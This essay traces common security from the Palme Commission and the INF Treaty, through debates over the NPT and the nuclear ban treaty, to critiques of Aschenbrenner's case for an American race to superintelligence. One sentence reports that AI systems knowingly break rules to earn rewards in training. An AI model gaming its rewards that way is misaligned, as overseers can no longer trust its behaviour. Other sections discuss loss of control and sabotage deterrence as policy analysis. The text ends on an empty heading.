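The Independent Commission on Disarmament and Security Issues began work in September 1980, when arms talks had stopped and both superpowers were preparing new weapons. Olof Palme, a former prime minister of Sweden, chaired it. The members came from NATO, the Warsaw Pact, neutral countries and the developing world, and spoke for themselves, not their governments. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Finally, a little optimism on nuclear arms reductions*, they included Cyrus Vance, a former American secretary of state, and Georgi Arbatov, a member of the Soviet Central Committee.

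Palme (1982), in *Statement by Mr. Olof Palme*, explained the commission's reasoning to the UN General Assembly. No country can defend itself against a nuclear attack, however many weapons it acquires, so military superiority cannot make its people safe. Their safety depends on the opponent's decisions as well as their own government's. Opponents must therefore seek security in cooperation, because "they can survive only together". SIPRI's *Policies for Common Security* (1985) quotes the commission's report as saying that "States can no longer seek security at each other's expense".

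Supporters of deterrence also believed that the two sides were at each other's mercy, but they thought this kept the peace. The commission replied that deterrence could not be foolproof and that a system that depended on it might suddenly collapse. It wanted to replace the threat of mutual destruction with a commitment to joint survival.

Several rules of conduct followed. Governments should aim for military parity and stop seeking superiority. Only the two sides together could decide what counted as parity, so they would have to keep negotiating. They should also abandon *linkage*, the practice of making arms talks a reward for good behaviour elsewhere. This advice was hard for Western governments to accept while Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan, because governments judge a rival's intentions partly by how it treats other countries.

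The commission proposed a ban on nuclear tests, a ban on chemical weapons and a zone in Central Europe free of battlefield nuclear weapons. NATO had deployed those weapons to make up for what it saw as its weakness in conventional forces. The commission therefore made rough parity in conventional forces a condition for removing nuclear weapons from Europe, and Palme complained that this point seemed to have been missed. The former diplomat Lars-Erik Lundin recalls that Western governments strongly resisted Palme's zone and were attached to a policy of using nuclear weapons first if necessary.

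### Gorbachev, Reagan and the INF Treaty

Three years after the commission reported, Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader and began to describe international security in similar terms. In *Gorbachev's Foreign Policy*, his foreign policy adviser Anatoli Cherniaev lists the principles of this "new political thinking". One was that no state can achieve security at the expense of others, which is almost the same as the commission's wording.

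The International Trade Union Confederation's *Common Security 2022* (2022) credits the Palme report with helping to inspire Gorbachev and Reagan to negotiate an end to the Cold War. Arbatov is the obvious link, since he founded Moscow's institute for the study of the United States and Canada and advised Soviet leaders from Brezhnev to Gorbachev, as The Moscow Times' *A True Perestroika Scholar* (2010) notes. Cherniaev denies that the academic institutes devised the policy. On his account, scholars supplied phrases such as the indivisibility of security only after Gorbachev had set the direction. The historian David Holloway takes a middle position in *Moving to Globalization*, arguing that the institutes gave Gorbachev no finished doctrine but that he could draw on specialists who had thought about these questions for years. Holloway also points out that many people around the world already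 believed that security in the nuclear age had to be mutual. Gorbachev could therefore have met the idea without reading the Palme report.

Gorbachev broke with earlier Soviet doctrine when he came to place the survival of humanity above the interests of any class. The Communist Party's 1961 programme had defined peaceful coexistence as "a form of the class struggle", so that even a period of calm served the eventual victory of socialism. Gorbachev's appeal was still universal, but it now rested on the danger nuclear war posed to everyone rather than on the claim that a single social system was best for everyone.

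Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan first met in Geneva in November 1985 and jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Palme Commission had reached the same conclusion in April 1982, and Reagan had used these words in a radio address that month. The statement did not commit either government to give up any weapons, and Cherniaev reports that Gorbachev left Geneva still regarding Reagan as the leader of a hostile imperialist world. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons by 2000. Western governments took this for propaganda, and several of his colleagues were cynical about it.

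The two countries made progress on a narrower question, land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In the 1970s the Soviet Union had begun deploying the SS-20, a new missile aimed mainly at Western Europe. NATO responded from 1983 by deploying American cruise missiles and the Pershing II, a missile that could hit Soviet targets within about ten minutes. Each deployment gave the other side less time to decide whether an attack was real. Reagan had proposed in 1981 that both countries give up such missiles, but the Soviet government had refused. Gorbachev at first demanded that any deal also limit the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop missile defences, but he dropped the demand in February 1987.

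Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. By June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. Inspectors from each country checked the other's declared stocks and watched the missiles being destroyed. For 13 years they could also inspect listed sites at short notice, and each country kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile plants. This was a major change from 1946, when Stalin opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil.

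The INF Treaty also had limits. It covered a few percent of the two arsenals and let both sides keep the warheads and guidance systems from the missiles they destroyed. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile.

### Why Soviet policy changed

Historians disagree about what motivated Gorbachev, and the answer affects how much credit the idea of common security deserves. *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) argues that material pressure mattered much more than earlier scholars had thought. Western companies had begun to spread research and production across many countries, and the Soviet Union, largely shut out of these networks, fell further behind. Cherniaev prefers another explanation but provides evidence for this one. Gorbachev argued at the first Central Committee meeting he chaired that only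 disarmament would free enough resources to rebuild the economy.

The timing also fits, since Marc Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* summarises the argument that top Soviet officials began to agonise over decline only in the early 1980s, just before Gorbachev took office. But economic weakness does not determine policy. Holloway cites Georgi Shakhnazarov, another Gorbachev adviser, who thought that a leader from the old guard would have reformed the economy on Chinese lines and kept up the military confrontation. China's leaders opened their economy without giving up one-party rule, so this alternative is not far-fetched.

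Those who credit Western military pressure can point out that the INF Treaty's terms closely resemble Reagan's 1981 offer, and that the Soviet Union accepted them only after NATO had missiles to trade. But NATO's deployments had also driven Soviet negotiators out of the missile talks in 1983, and the breakthrough came under a different Soviet leader. The evidence is weaker for the more popular claim that SDI forced the Soviet Union to give in. Gorbachev did think the Americans were using SDI to wear his country out. But he said publicly that the Soviet Union could make it ineffective for a tenth of its cost, and Holloway calls the claim "quite misleading".

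Cherniaev gives most of the credit to Gorbachev's moral sense and good judgement, as one might expect from a loyal adviser. Holloway argues more carefully that the new thinking guided decisions, helped to justify them at home and reassured foreign governments about Soviet intentions. In December 1988, for example, Gorbachev explained his principles at the United Nations and announced large cuts in Soviet forces without asking for anything in return. The cuts saved money, but a leader interested only in money might have tried to trade them for concessions first.

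Suri (2002), in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, concludes that any convincing explanation must include both the leaders and the economic and social forces around them. This seems right for the INF Treaty. The missiles were a small part of Soviet military spending, so savings alone do not explain why Gorbachev accepted foreign inspectors and gave up twice as many missiles as the United States. Economic trouble gave him a strong reason to end the arms race, and the belief that neither side could be safe alone made concessions look less like defeat.

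### "Our" weapons and "theirs"

Common security was a doctrine for states that could destroy each other. Most countries had no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, gave them a different status from the nuclear powers. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, all of which had tested a bomb before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Article VI requires the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no date.

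The NPT is an unequal bargain, but its weaker members also gain from it. A country that gives up nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours do the same, which eases the security dilemma between them. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and critics in India called the treaty "nuclear apartheid". North Korea joined and later withdrew.

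In a 1999 article, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson examined how Western experts justified this division, and he restated the argument in *A Double Standard on Nuclear Weapons?* (2006). He found the same assumption on both sides of politics. Kenneth Adelman, a Reagan official, saw the real danger in "some miserable Third World country". Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked for disarmament for decades, wanted "more responsible countries" to keep the bomb to deter such states. Gusterson traced this way of speaking to what the literary scholar Edward Said called *Orientalism*, the habit of describing the East as the opposite of the West, so that "we" are disciplined and "they" are impulsive.

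Gusterson identified four common arguments against the spread of nuclear weapons to the Third World:

- poor countries cannot afford them;
- deterrence between such countries would be unstable;
- their engineers and armed forces lack the skill to keep the weapons safe;
- their governments are too immature or fanatical to be trusted.

Gusterson replied to criticism of India's spending by noting that the United States spent 4 percent of its national income on its armed forces in the 1990s and India 2.8 percent, while millions of Americans lived in poverty. He admitted that the criticism was not necessarily wrong. The same share of income was also a greater sacrifice for India, because the average Indian earned a small fraction of what the average American did. Indians could object to the spending for that reason, but it gives foreign governments no special right to forbid it.

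The argument about stability relied on geography. Experts said that missiles between India and Pakistan would arrive in minutes, whereas Soviet and American leaders had half an hour to think. Gusterson pointed out that missiles on submarines near an enemy's coast never gave that much warning, and neither did the American Jupiter missiles once stationed in Turkey. During the 1980s American strategists themselves worried that accurate missiles with several warheads would force each superpower to "use it or lose it". The INF Treaty supports his point, since it removed missiles whose short flight times had frightened both sides in Europe.

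Events since then have given some support to the pessimists. India and Pakistan fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and exchanged missile and drone strikes in May 2025. But neither used a nuclear weapon, and the Soviet Union and China also fought over their border in 1969, when both had the bomb. The anxiety is not only Western. *The India-Pakistan Conflict*, by the Pakistani physicists Pervez Hoodbhoy and Mian, described repeated nuclear threats and an "apparent fearlessness" among leaders and the public during the crisis of 2002.

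The safety record supports Gusterson. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and in 1979 a training program made American warning screens show a massive Soviet attack. India accidentally fired an unarmed missile into Pakistan in 2022. The political scientist Scott Sagan expects more accidents and crises in South Asia, but he had earlier found similar dangers in the American arsenal. He attributes these dangers to how large military organisations work, not to national character. Someone who shares his view can oppose the spread of nuclear weapons without trusting the countries that already have them.

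The claim about immature governments also has a poor record. American officials once thought Mao's China too reckless to have the bomb and considered attacking its nuclear sites, yet after its first test in 1964 China promised never to use nuclear weapons first and kept a small arsenal for decades. The United States is the only state that has used nuclear weapons in war. Non-Western governments make such judgements too. Peace Science Digest's *What does Masculinity and East/West thinking have to do with Nuclear Weapons?* summarises research by R. Das in which Indian officials depict Pakistan much as Americans have depicted India.

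Gusterson undermines confidence that "we" can be trusted with nuclear weapons, but he does not show that their spread is harmless. Each new arsenal adds opportunities for accident and miscalculation, whoever owns it. If no government can be trusted with the bomb forever, the consistent conclusion is that none should have it, as the campaign for a ban argued.

### The ban treaty and its opponents

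Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. Arms control talks usually dealt with the balance between arsenals, but participants at these conferences discussed what a nuclear explosion would do to people and whether doctors and relief workers could help the survivors. This shifted the focus from the security of states to the safety of their inhabitants. It also let countries without nuclear weapons speak with authority, since their people could be victims too.

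A UN working group then voted 68 to 22, with 13 abstentions, to recommend negotiations on a ban. According to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the group, every vote against came from an American ally, and the United States called such efforts "unrealistic". Negotiators adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, a NATO member, cast the only vote against, and Singapore abstained. The treaty entered into force in January 2021. It forbids members to develop, test, possess or host nuclear weapons, or to use or threaten to use them.

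By November 2026, the treaty had 75 parties and 26 other signatories, together more than half of the 197 states counted in Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026). None of the parties or signatories has nuclear weapons. The nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the treaty's first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026, according to the Associated Press story *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (WPXI). The parties asked the absent governments to keep nuclear weapons under human control and warned against using AI in command and early warning systems.

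The United States, Britain and France objected to the treaty on the day it was adopted. They said it ignored the realities of international security, offered no solution to North Korea's weapons, and was incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years. Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the United Nations, had said earlier that year that she wanted a world without nuclear weapons for her family, but doubted that North Korea would agree to a ban. On this view, a democracy that signed would disarm while its most dangerous rivals kept their weapons.

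This reply is strongest on verification. The treaty text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) requires the parties to designate an international authority to negotiate and verify the end of a member's nuclear programme. It does not name the authority or specify in detail what it would inspect. A government that feared another state was hiding weapons would need those details before it gave up its own, as the negotiators of 1946 and 1987 understood.

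The nuclear powers have long argued instead for gradual reductions as conditions improve. This is less convincing, because those conditions depend partly on their own behaviour, and each of them can cite the others' weapons as a reason to wait. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Khalilur Rahman, the president of the General Assembly, said that this left the two countries without binding limits for the first time since 1972, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026).

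Supporters expect the treaty to work slowly, by making nuclear weapons less respectable. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*, the treaty will not eliminate any weapons by itself but can strengthen the norm against their use. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said that the 2026 conference had already influenced nuclear states, citing a British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and a French law that widened compensation for test victims. Both concern damage from past tests, and neither government has reduced its reliance on nuclear weapons.

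### Identity, sovereignty and the nuclear states

Rhys Lewis-Jones offers a psychological explanation for this refusal in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*. A nuclear war could destroy any state that took part in it, so he finds it strange that governments stake their survival on deterrence. As evidence of the danger, he cites a war game about Taiwan in which three of 15 rounds ended in large nuclear exchanges, with hundreds of millions of casualties. He concludes that nuclear states are protecting their *ontological security*, a stable sense of who they are, rather than their survival. Familiar routines provide this sense even when they are dangerous. For example, a country can define what it stands for through its rivalry with an ideological enemy. Lewis-Jones also sees a statement of identity in NATO's declaration that it will remain a nuclear alliance for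 as long as nuclear weapons exist.

A simpler explanation is that governments may judge disarming to be riskier than deterrence. They could be wrong, but their reason would still be survival. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. It is doubtful that Ukraine could have used those weapons, but other governments have noticed that it was invaded after giving them up.

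The theory of identity is also hard to test. It can explain both why NATO keeps nuclear weapons and why Gorbachev gave some up, since he had changed his idea of the Soviet Union's purpose. Unless researchers can establish a state's identity without looking at its weapons policy, the theory will fit every outcome. Its practical advice is easier to assess. Lewis-Jones argues that an appeal to humanity's survival will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national security, which is roughly what happened in the 1980s.

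Uchaev and Kvartalnov trace the obstacle to ideas about time. Calling something an existential threat means saying that what it threatens may end. A national leader can say this about a country without questioning the existence of countries, but saying it about humanity challenges the modern expectation that history will continue indefinitely. They argue that the system of sovereign states depends on this expectation. Attempts at macrosecuritization therefore become attempts to change that system, which gives officials who work within it a reason to "eternalize" nuclear weapons instead.

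The argument fits the Russell–Einstein Manifesto well, since its signatories moved directly from the danger of extinction to limits on sovereignty. It fits the ban treaty less well. The treaty is an ordinary agreement between sovereign states, yet governments that rely on nuclear weapons rejected it. Palme had asked for much less, and told the General Assembly that his proposals did not require governments to give up their basic convictions. The INF Treaty did not require that either, and the United States and the Soviet Union both still relied on nuclear deterrence after the last of the missiles it banned had been eliminated.

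## Situational Awareness and the case for an American lead

Palme and Gorbachev held that rivals armed with nuclear weapons could be safe only together. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 165-page essay series *Situational Awareness* argued nearly the opposite about superintelligence, claiming that the world would be safest if the United States and its allies built it well before anyone else. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on ways to control future AI systems. According to Aalborg University, OpenAI fired him that April after he raised concerns about security. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the series as reportedly influential in American policy circles. Several of its critics accept much of his account of the technology but dispute the strategy he based on it.

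### Aschenbrenner's five premises

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* first argues that superintelligence is near. It compares OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 to a preschooler and its 2023 model GPT-4 to a clever high-school student. Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power behind leading models was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms made it about three times as effective each year, for a combined yearly gain of about tenfold. He expected another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by 2027, which made it "strikingly plausible" that companies would then have *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. He argued that hundreds of millions of copies could take over AI research and make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less. This feedback loop, often called an *intelligence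 explosion*, would soon produce superintelligence.

An August 2024 article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, questioned the early date and noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his forecast. The fund later grew to more than $1.5 billion. His financial interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it does not refute it. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his predictions, finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on how governments would behave. By October 2026, according to Rendall and colleagues, many people expected AGI within a decade and a few thought it had already arrived.

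The next premise is that superintelligence would give its owner a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on international rivalry, Aschenbrenner illustrated this with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition. The coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's technological lead over Iraq.

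Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison does not show that a nuclear power would be equally helpless. Aschenbrenner also argued that superintelligence could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, sabotage them with tiny drones and build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Nobody can test either claim yet, but a government might fear for its deterrent long before the threat was real.

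Aschenbrenner's third premise was that China could compete. In 2024 Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he thought they could probably do so in large numbers within a few years. China had also added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the entire capacity of the United States, and he expected power to be the main limit on the largest data centres. American companies had better algorithms, but he thought Chinese spies could easily steal them. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) highlighted his warning that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

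This part of the argument depends heavily on the risk of theft. If the laboratories became secure, the United States would keep a comfortable lead and have less reason to hurry. Supporters and opponents of a race can therefore both favour better security.

The fourth premise is that an authoritarian victory would be disastrous. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse orders, but a ruler with superintelligence could use obedient robots, mass surveillance and near-perfect lie detection. No coup or revolt could then succeed, and the regime might last forever. Aschenbrenner cited China's detention of Uyghurs, its suppression of freedom in Hong Kong and its threats to Taiwan as reasons not to trust the Communist Party with such power. He said he valued democracy because "I don't know what the right values are", and a free society can discover and correct its mistakes.

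Finally, Aschenbrenner argued that a large lead would make everyone safer. Controlling systems much smarter than people is an unsolved problem, though he thought it solvable. A country two years ahead could stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to work on it, whereas a country two months ahead would not risk stopping. The leader could also offer other countries peaceful uses of the technology if they accepted its safety rules, as the United States had done with nuclear power. He called this "the only path that's been shown to work".

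He dismissed a treaty between equals as "fanciful". He argued that any government that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also see that falling a few months behind might mean permanent defeat. Each side would therefore be tempted to break out of the agreement and expect the other to do the same. The INF Treaty is a counterexample to his claim that only one path works, since two rivals with similar arsenals agreed to destroy missiles and admit inspectors. But neither could have dominated the other by secretly keeping a few of those missiles, so the temptation to cheat was much smaller than he described.

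### The call for a Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner expected the American government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, in a programme he called the Project. In the chapter of that name he argued that company executives should not control something like "the nuclear button", and that only a government could manage the safety problems and lead a coalition of democracies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a similar coalition in an "entente strategy" that October.

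In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that lawmakers fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The original Manhattan Project began because of fears that Germany would build an atomic bomb. The comparison implied that another government was trying to build AGI first, but people disagreed about whether China was doing so.

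The recommendation came five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, but the timing alone does not show that he caused it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) judged that the idea was gaining influence but had not yet changed American military or industrial policy much. Most policymakers still wanted a general technological lead over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

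### Whether the essays help create the race

Gideon Futerman, who posted *Against Aschenbrenner* under the name Deogin, accused Aschenbrenner of helping to create the danger he described. If officials come to believe that national survival depends on superintelligence, they will fund a crash programme, rivals will notice it, and the race will become real. Aschenbrenner described his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that he was predicting a government project, not recommending one. But the same essays told readers that the United States "must win", and even a prediction can influence the people it describes.

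Futerman objects more specifically to Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to get ahead by treating AI as a matter of national survival, and then to slow down for safety. Officials who have learned to see every month of delay as a danger may be unable to slow down. American scientists continued the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme, and during the Cold War the United States feared a "missile gap" that turned out not to exist. If AI followed this pattern, officials would keep finding reasons to think their lead was too small to risk slowing down.

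One commenter on Futerman's post objected that he treated the matter as a choice between two stories and ignored the incentives behind them. The commenter argued that Aschenbrenner had considered an international treaty and found it unstable, and that his concern for American power served a larger aim of protecting humanity's freedom. The commenter pointed to Aschenbrenner's statement that he did not know what the right values were.

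Futerman admitted overlooking the passage on treaties but still thought the motive made little practical difference. He also doubted that American security agencies had a good record of protecting freedom and variety. He argued that the failure of a treaty alone would not justify a national project, because governments could still use ordinary regulation and technical standards. Another reader thought political opposition to sensible action was too strong, and asked what alternative to Aschenbrenner's approach remained if neither a pause nor a common effort to protect humanity was likely. That reader favoured approaching national security officials, while expecting this to lead to a Manhattan Project for AI.

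The first reader is right about incentives, because a change of language cannot remove a conflict of interest. If China would break any agreement, describing AI as a common danger would not make it comply. But the problem Futerman raises about using up the lead would remain even if Aschenbrenner were right about China.

### How much safety a lead buys

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modelled this problem mathematically in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

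A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by *d*. The follower can overtake by dropping its safety level more than *d* below the leader's, but this raises the risk of disaster. It will do so only if it prefers winning at greater risk to letting the leader win more safely, which requires its safety level to be more than (1 − *e*) times the leader's. The leader therefore has to keep its own safety level low enough to make overtaking unattractive, which means no higher than *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

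With a lead of 0.25 and complete enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. Doubling the lead to 0.5 reduces that chance to 50%. Halving the enmity instead has the same effect, and if enmity falls to 0.25, the leader can be completely safe.

The model supports Aschenbrenner's belief that a larger lead increases safety. It also supports his critics, because convincing each government that the other's victory would be as bad as extinction raises *e*. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams can also increase the danger. So can giving teams better information about one another's skill, because a team that knows it is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. The finding about information is not evidence against treaty inspections, since the teams in the model cannot make agreements.

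A real government would also have to choose to use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would, and point out that the Trump administration has promised "global AI dominance" but shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people want. They also find it unclear how the leading country would establish a worldwide safety regime. It would have to intimidate China into accepting the rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses, and China would have to refrain from attacking first. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator in the United States.

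Rendall and colleagues group the dangers of a race into three: the United States could lose, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of AI, meaning they could no longer correct or stop advanced systems. Aschenbrenner acknowledged all three and saw a large American lead as the best protection against losing the race and losing control of AI. The risk of war is harder for him to answer, because the larger the American lead, the more China would have to fear from waiting.

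It is uncertain whether a government would attack to stop a rival's AI programme, and Rendall and colleagues themselves give reasons to doubt it. Superintelligence still sounds like science fiction to many officials, and it is hard to imagine a country risking nuclear war over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw an intelligence explosion under way in another country. Rendall and colleagues also warn that a race would make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

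The risk of losing control of AI would remain even if the strongest country won without a fight. Rendall and colleagues report that AI systems already knowingly break rules to earn rewards in training. They recommend that governments share methods for controlling AI, even with rivals. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. Sharing such methods requires no treaty and need not reveal how to build a more powerful system, though control methods may be harder to separate from that knowledge in AI than in nuclear weapons.

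### *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the case for a race but argue that those assumptions make racing self-defeating. If superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent, China and Russia would see an American project to build it as a threat to their survival. They might use cyberattacks or limited strikes against data centres and chip factories before the project was finished.

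The United States could escape this danger in three ways, none of them promising. If its rivals did not understand what superintelligence could do, they would not be racing to build it, and the United States would have no need to hurry. The project might stay secret, but its data centres would be enormous and its power use hard to hide. Or the rivals might expect to win, but only if the race were so close that nobody had time for safety. Theft presents a similar problem, since rivals will keep up if they can steal the technology, and preventing them from stealing it gives them more reason to attack.

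The same assumptions make loss of control more dangerous, because an AI that could defeat every army would also be the worst kind to lose control of. Katzke and Futerman argue that one country could gain such an advantage only if progress were extremely fast, because rivals would catch up with a slower project or interfere with it. Such fast progress would leave researchers little time to adapt their methods of control. Finally, the few people in charge of the system would have as large an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Aschenbrenner wanted a government chain of command and relied on the American constitution to restrain those in charge. Katzke and Futerman reply that courts and legislatures may be unable to check power on this scale.

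They conclude that countries face a *trust dilemma* rather than a *prisoner's dilemma*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each country prefers to hold back if the other does too, and races only if it expects the other to race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar result step by step. They define racing as acting mainly to get AGI before others, and judge it only by national self-interest. They start with the payoffs that a supporter of racing might assign, then revise them as they add objections. The numbers below are illustrative, and higher numbers are better for the country concerned.

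| | Neither races | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Case for racing** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **With the risks of a race** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **With doubts that the winner would dominate** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma** | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see less value in a race between two countries because speed makes several kinds of disaster more likely. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems. Tests for dangerous abilities are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping after a bad result. Even if researchers learned to make AI do what its owners want, the owners could still misuse it, a frightened rival could still start a war, and people could still gradually hand over power to AI systems.

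Supporters of racing reply that researchers can learn to control advanced AI only by working with it, and that it could do much of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of technical work, but they say laws, treaties and public debate would still take time.

Winning the AI race may be less valuable than it seems, because a country might need to be many steps ahead to dominate its rivals. Followers can catch up by stealing a model or by training their own on its answers. Experts generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 would stop the most capable foreign intelligence services. An intelligence explosion could still open a large gap, but a country that lost control of its AI in the process would gain nothing from being ahead.

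Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's third row does not quite establish that a country should hold back. In it, racing and holding back are equally good if the rival holds back, but racing is better if the rival races, so any doubt about the rival slightly favours racing. To complete the argument, they need their further claims that cooperation has its own benefits and that restraint makes a rival less likely to race. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

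With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a country should hold back even with much more doubt about its rival. It needs to think there is only more than about an 11% chance that the rival will do the same, so even very imperfect inspections could be good enough. But this result depends on the low value they give to victory. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the country would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

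A government could believe that these dangers are real and still race. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it regards Chinese domination as no better than loss of control. A government that cared only about national survival would choose the 10% risk, even though it endangers all of humanity. As Nathan Sears argued, any threat to humanity is also a threat to the nation, but a government may still accept it to avoid another threat that it thinks is more likely.

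Inspections are the practical difficulty. Arms control treaties are rare partly because inspections thorough enough to confirm that a country is complying may also reveal enough to help plan an attack, as the Soviet Union feared in 1946. Katzke and Futerman agree that this rules out a treaty on AI in general, which has uses throughout the economy. They think a project to build superintelligence would be easier to police because it would need the largest data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. This is less certain than they suggest, since companies use the same chips and much the same methods for commercial models. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that better algorithms, or a way to spread training over many sites, would make such a project harder to detect.

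### Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang on mutual sabotage

One can also oppose a race without trusting a rival or appealing to humanity. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, made such a case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They feared that officials would reason like those in the Cold War who said "Better dead than Red", meaning that they preferred nuclear war to defeat. Such officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind.

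Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that the great powers deter one another from building superintelligence. If one country came close, its rivals would sabotage the project in secret, attack its computers openly or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Each country would know this and see no point in trying. They called the arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argued that threatening sabotage would cost less than a race and be less likely to fail.

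The plan shares Aschenbrenner's assumptions about the value of superintelligence and the hostility of rivals, but it leads to restraint, so a national framing does not necessarily favour racing. It also differs from the Palme Commission's idea of common security, because it depends on each country's willingness to attack.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the plan deserves further study but doubt that it would last. As algorithms and chips improved, a country could eventually build dangerous systems without a huge data centre. Secret sabotage might also stop working as projects became better protected. Even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have done severe damage to a chosen target. If sabotage failed, only the threat of missiles would remain, and faulty intelligence might lead a government to fire them at the wrong data centre.

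Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that a race could also lead to a nuclear crisis, and they cannot say which course is more dangerous. A few years of deterrence would at least give researchers and diplomats more time. But the plan could work only if every major government believed in it, because a country that did not expect an attack would have no reason to hold back.

### An invented example

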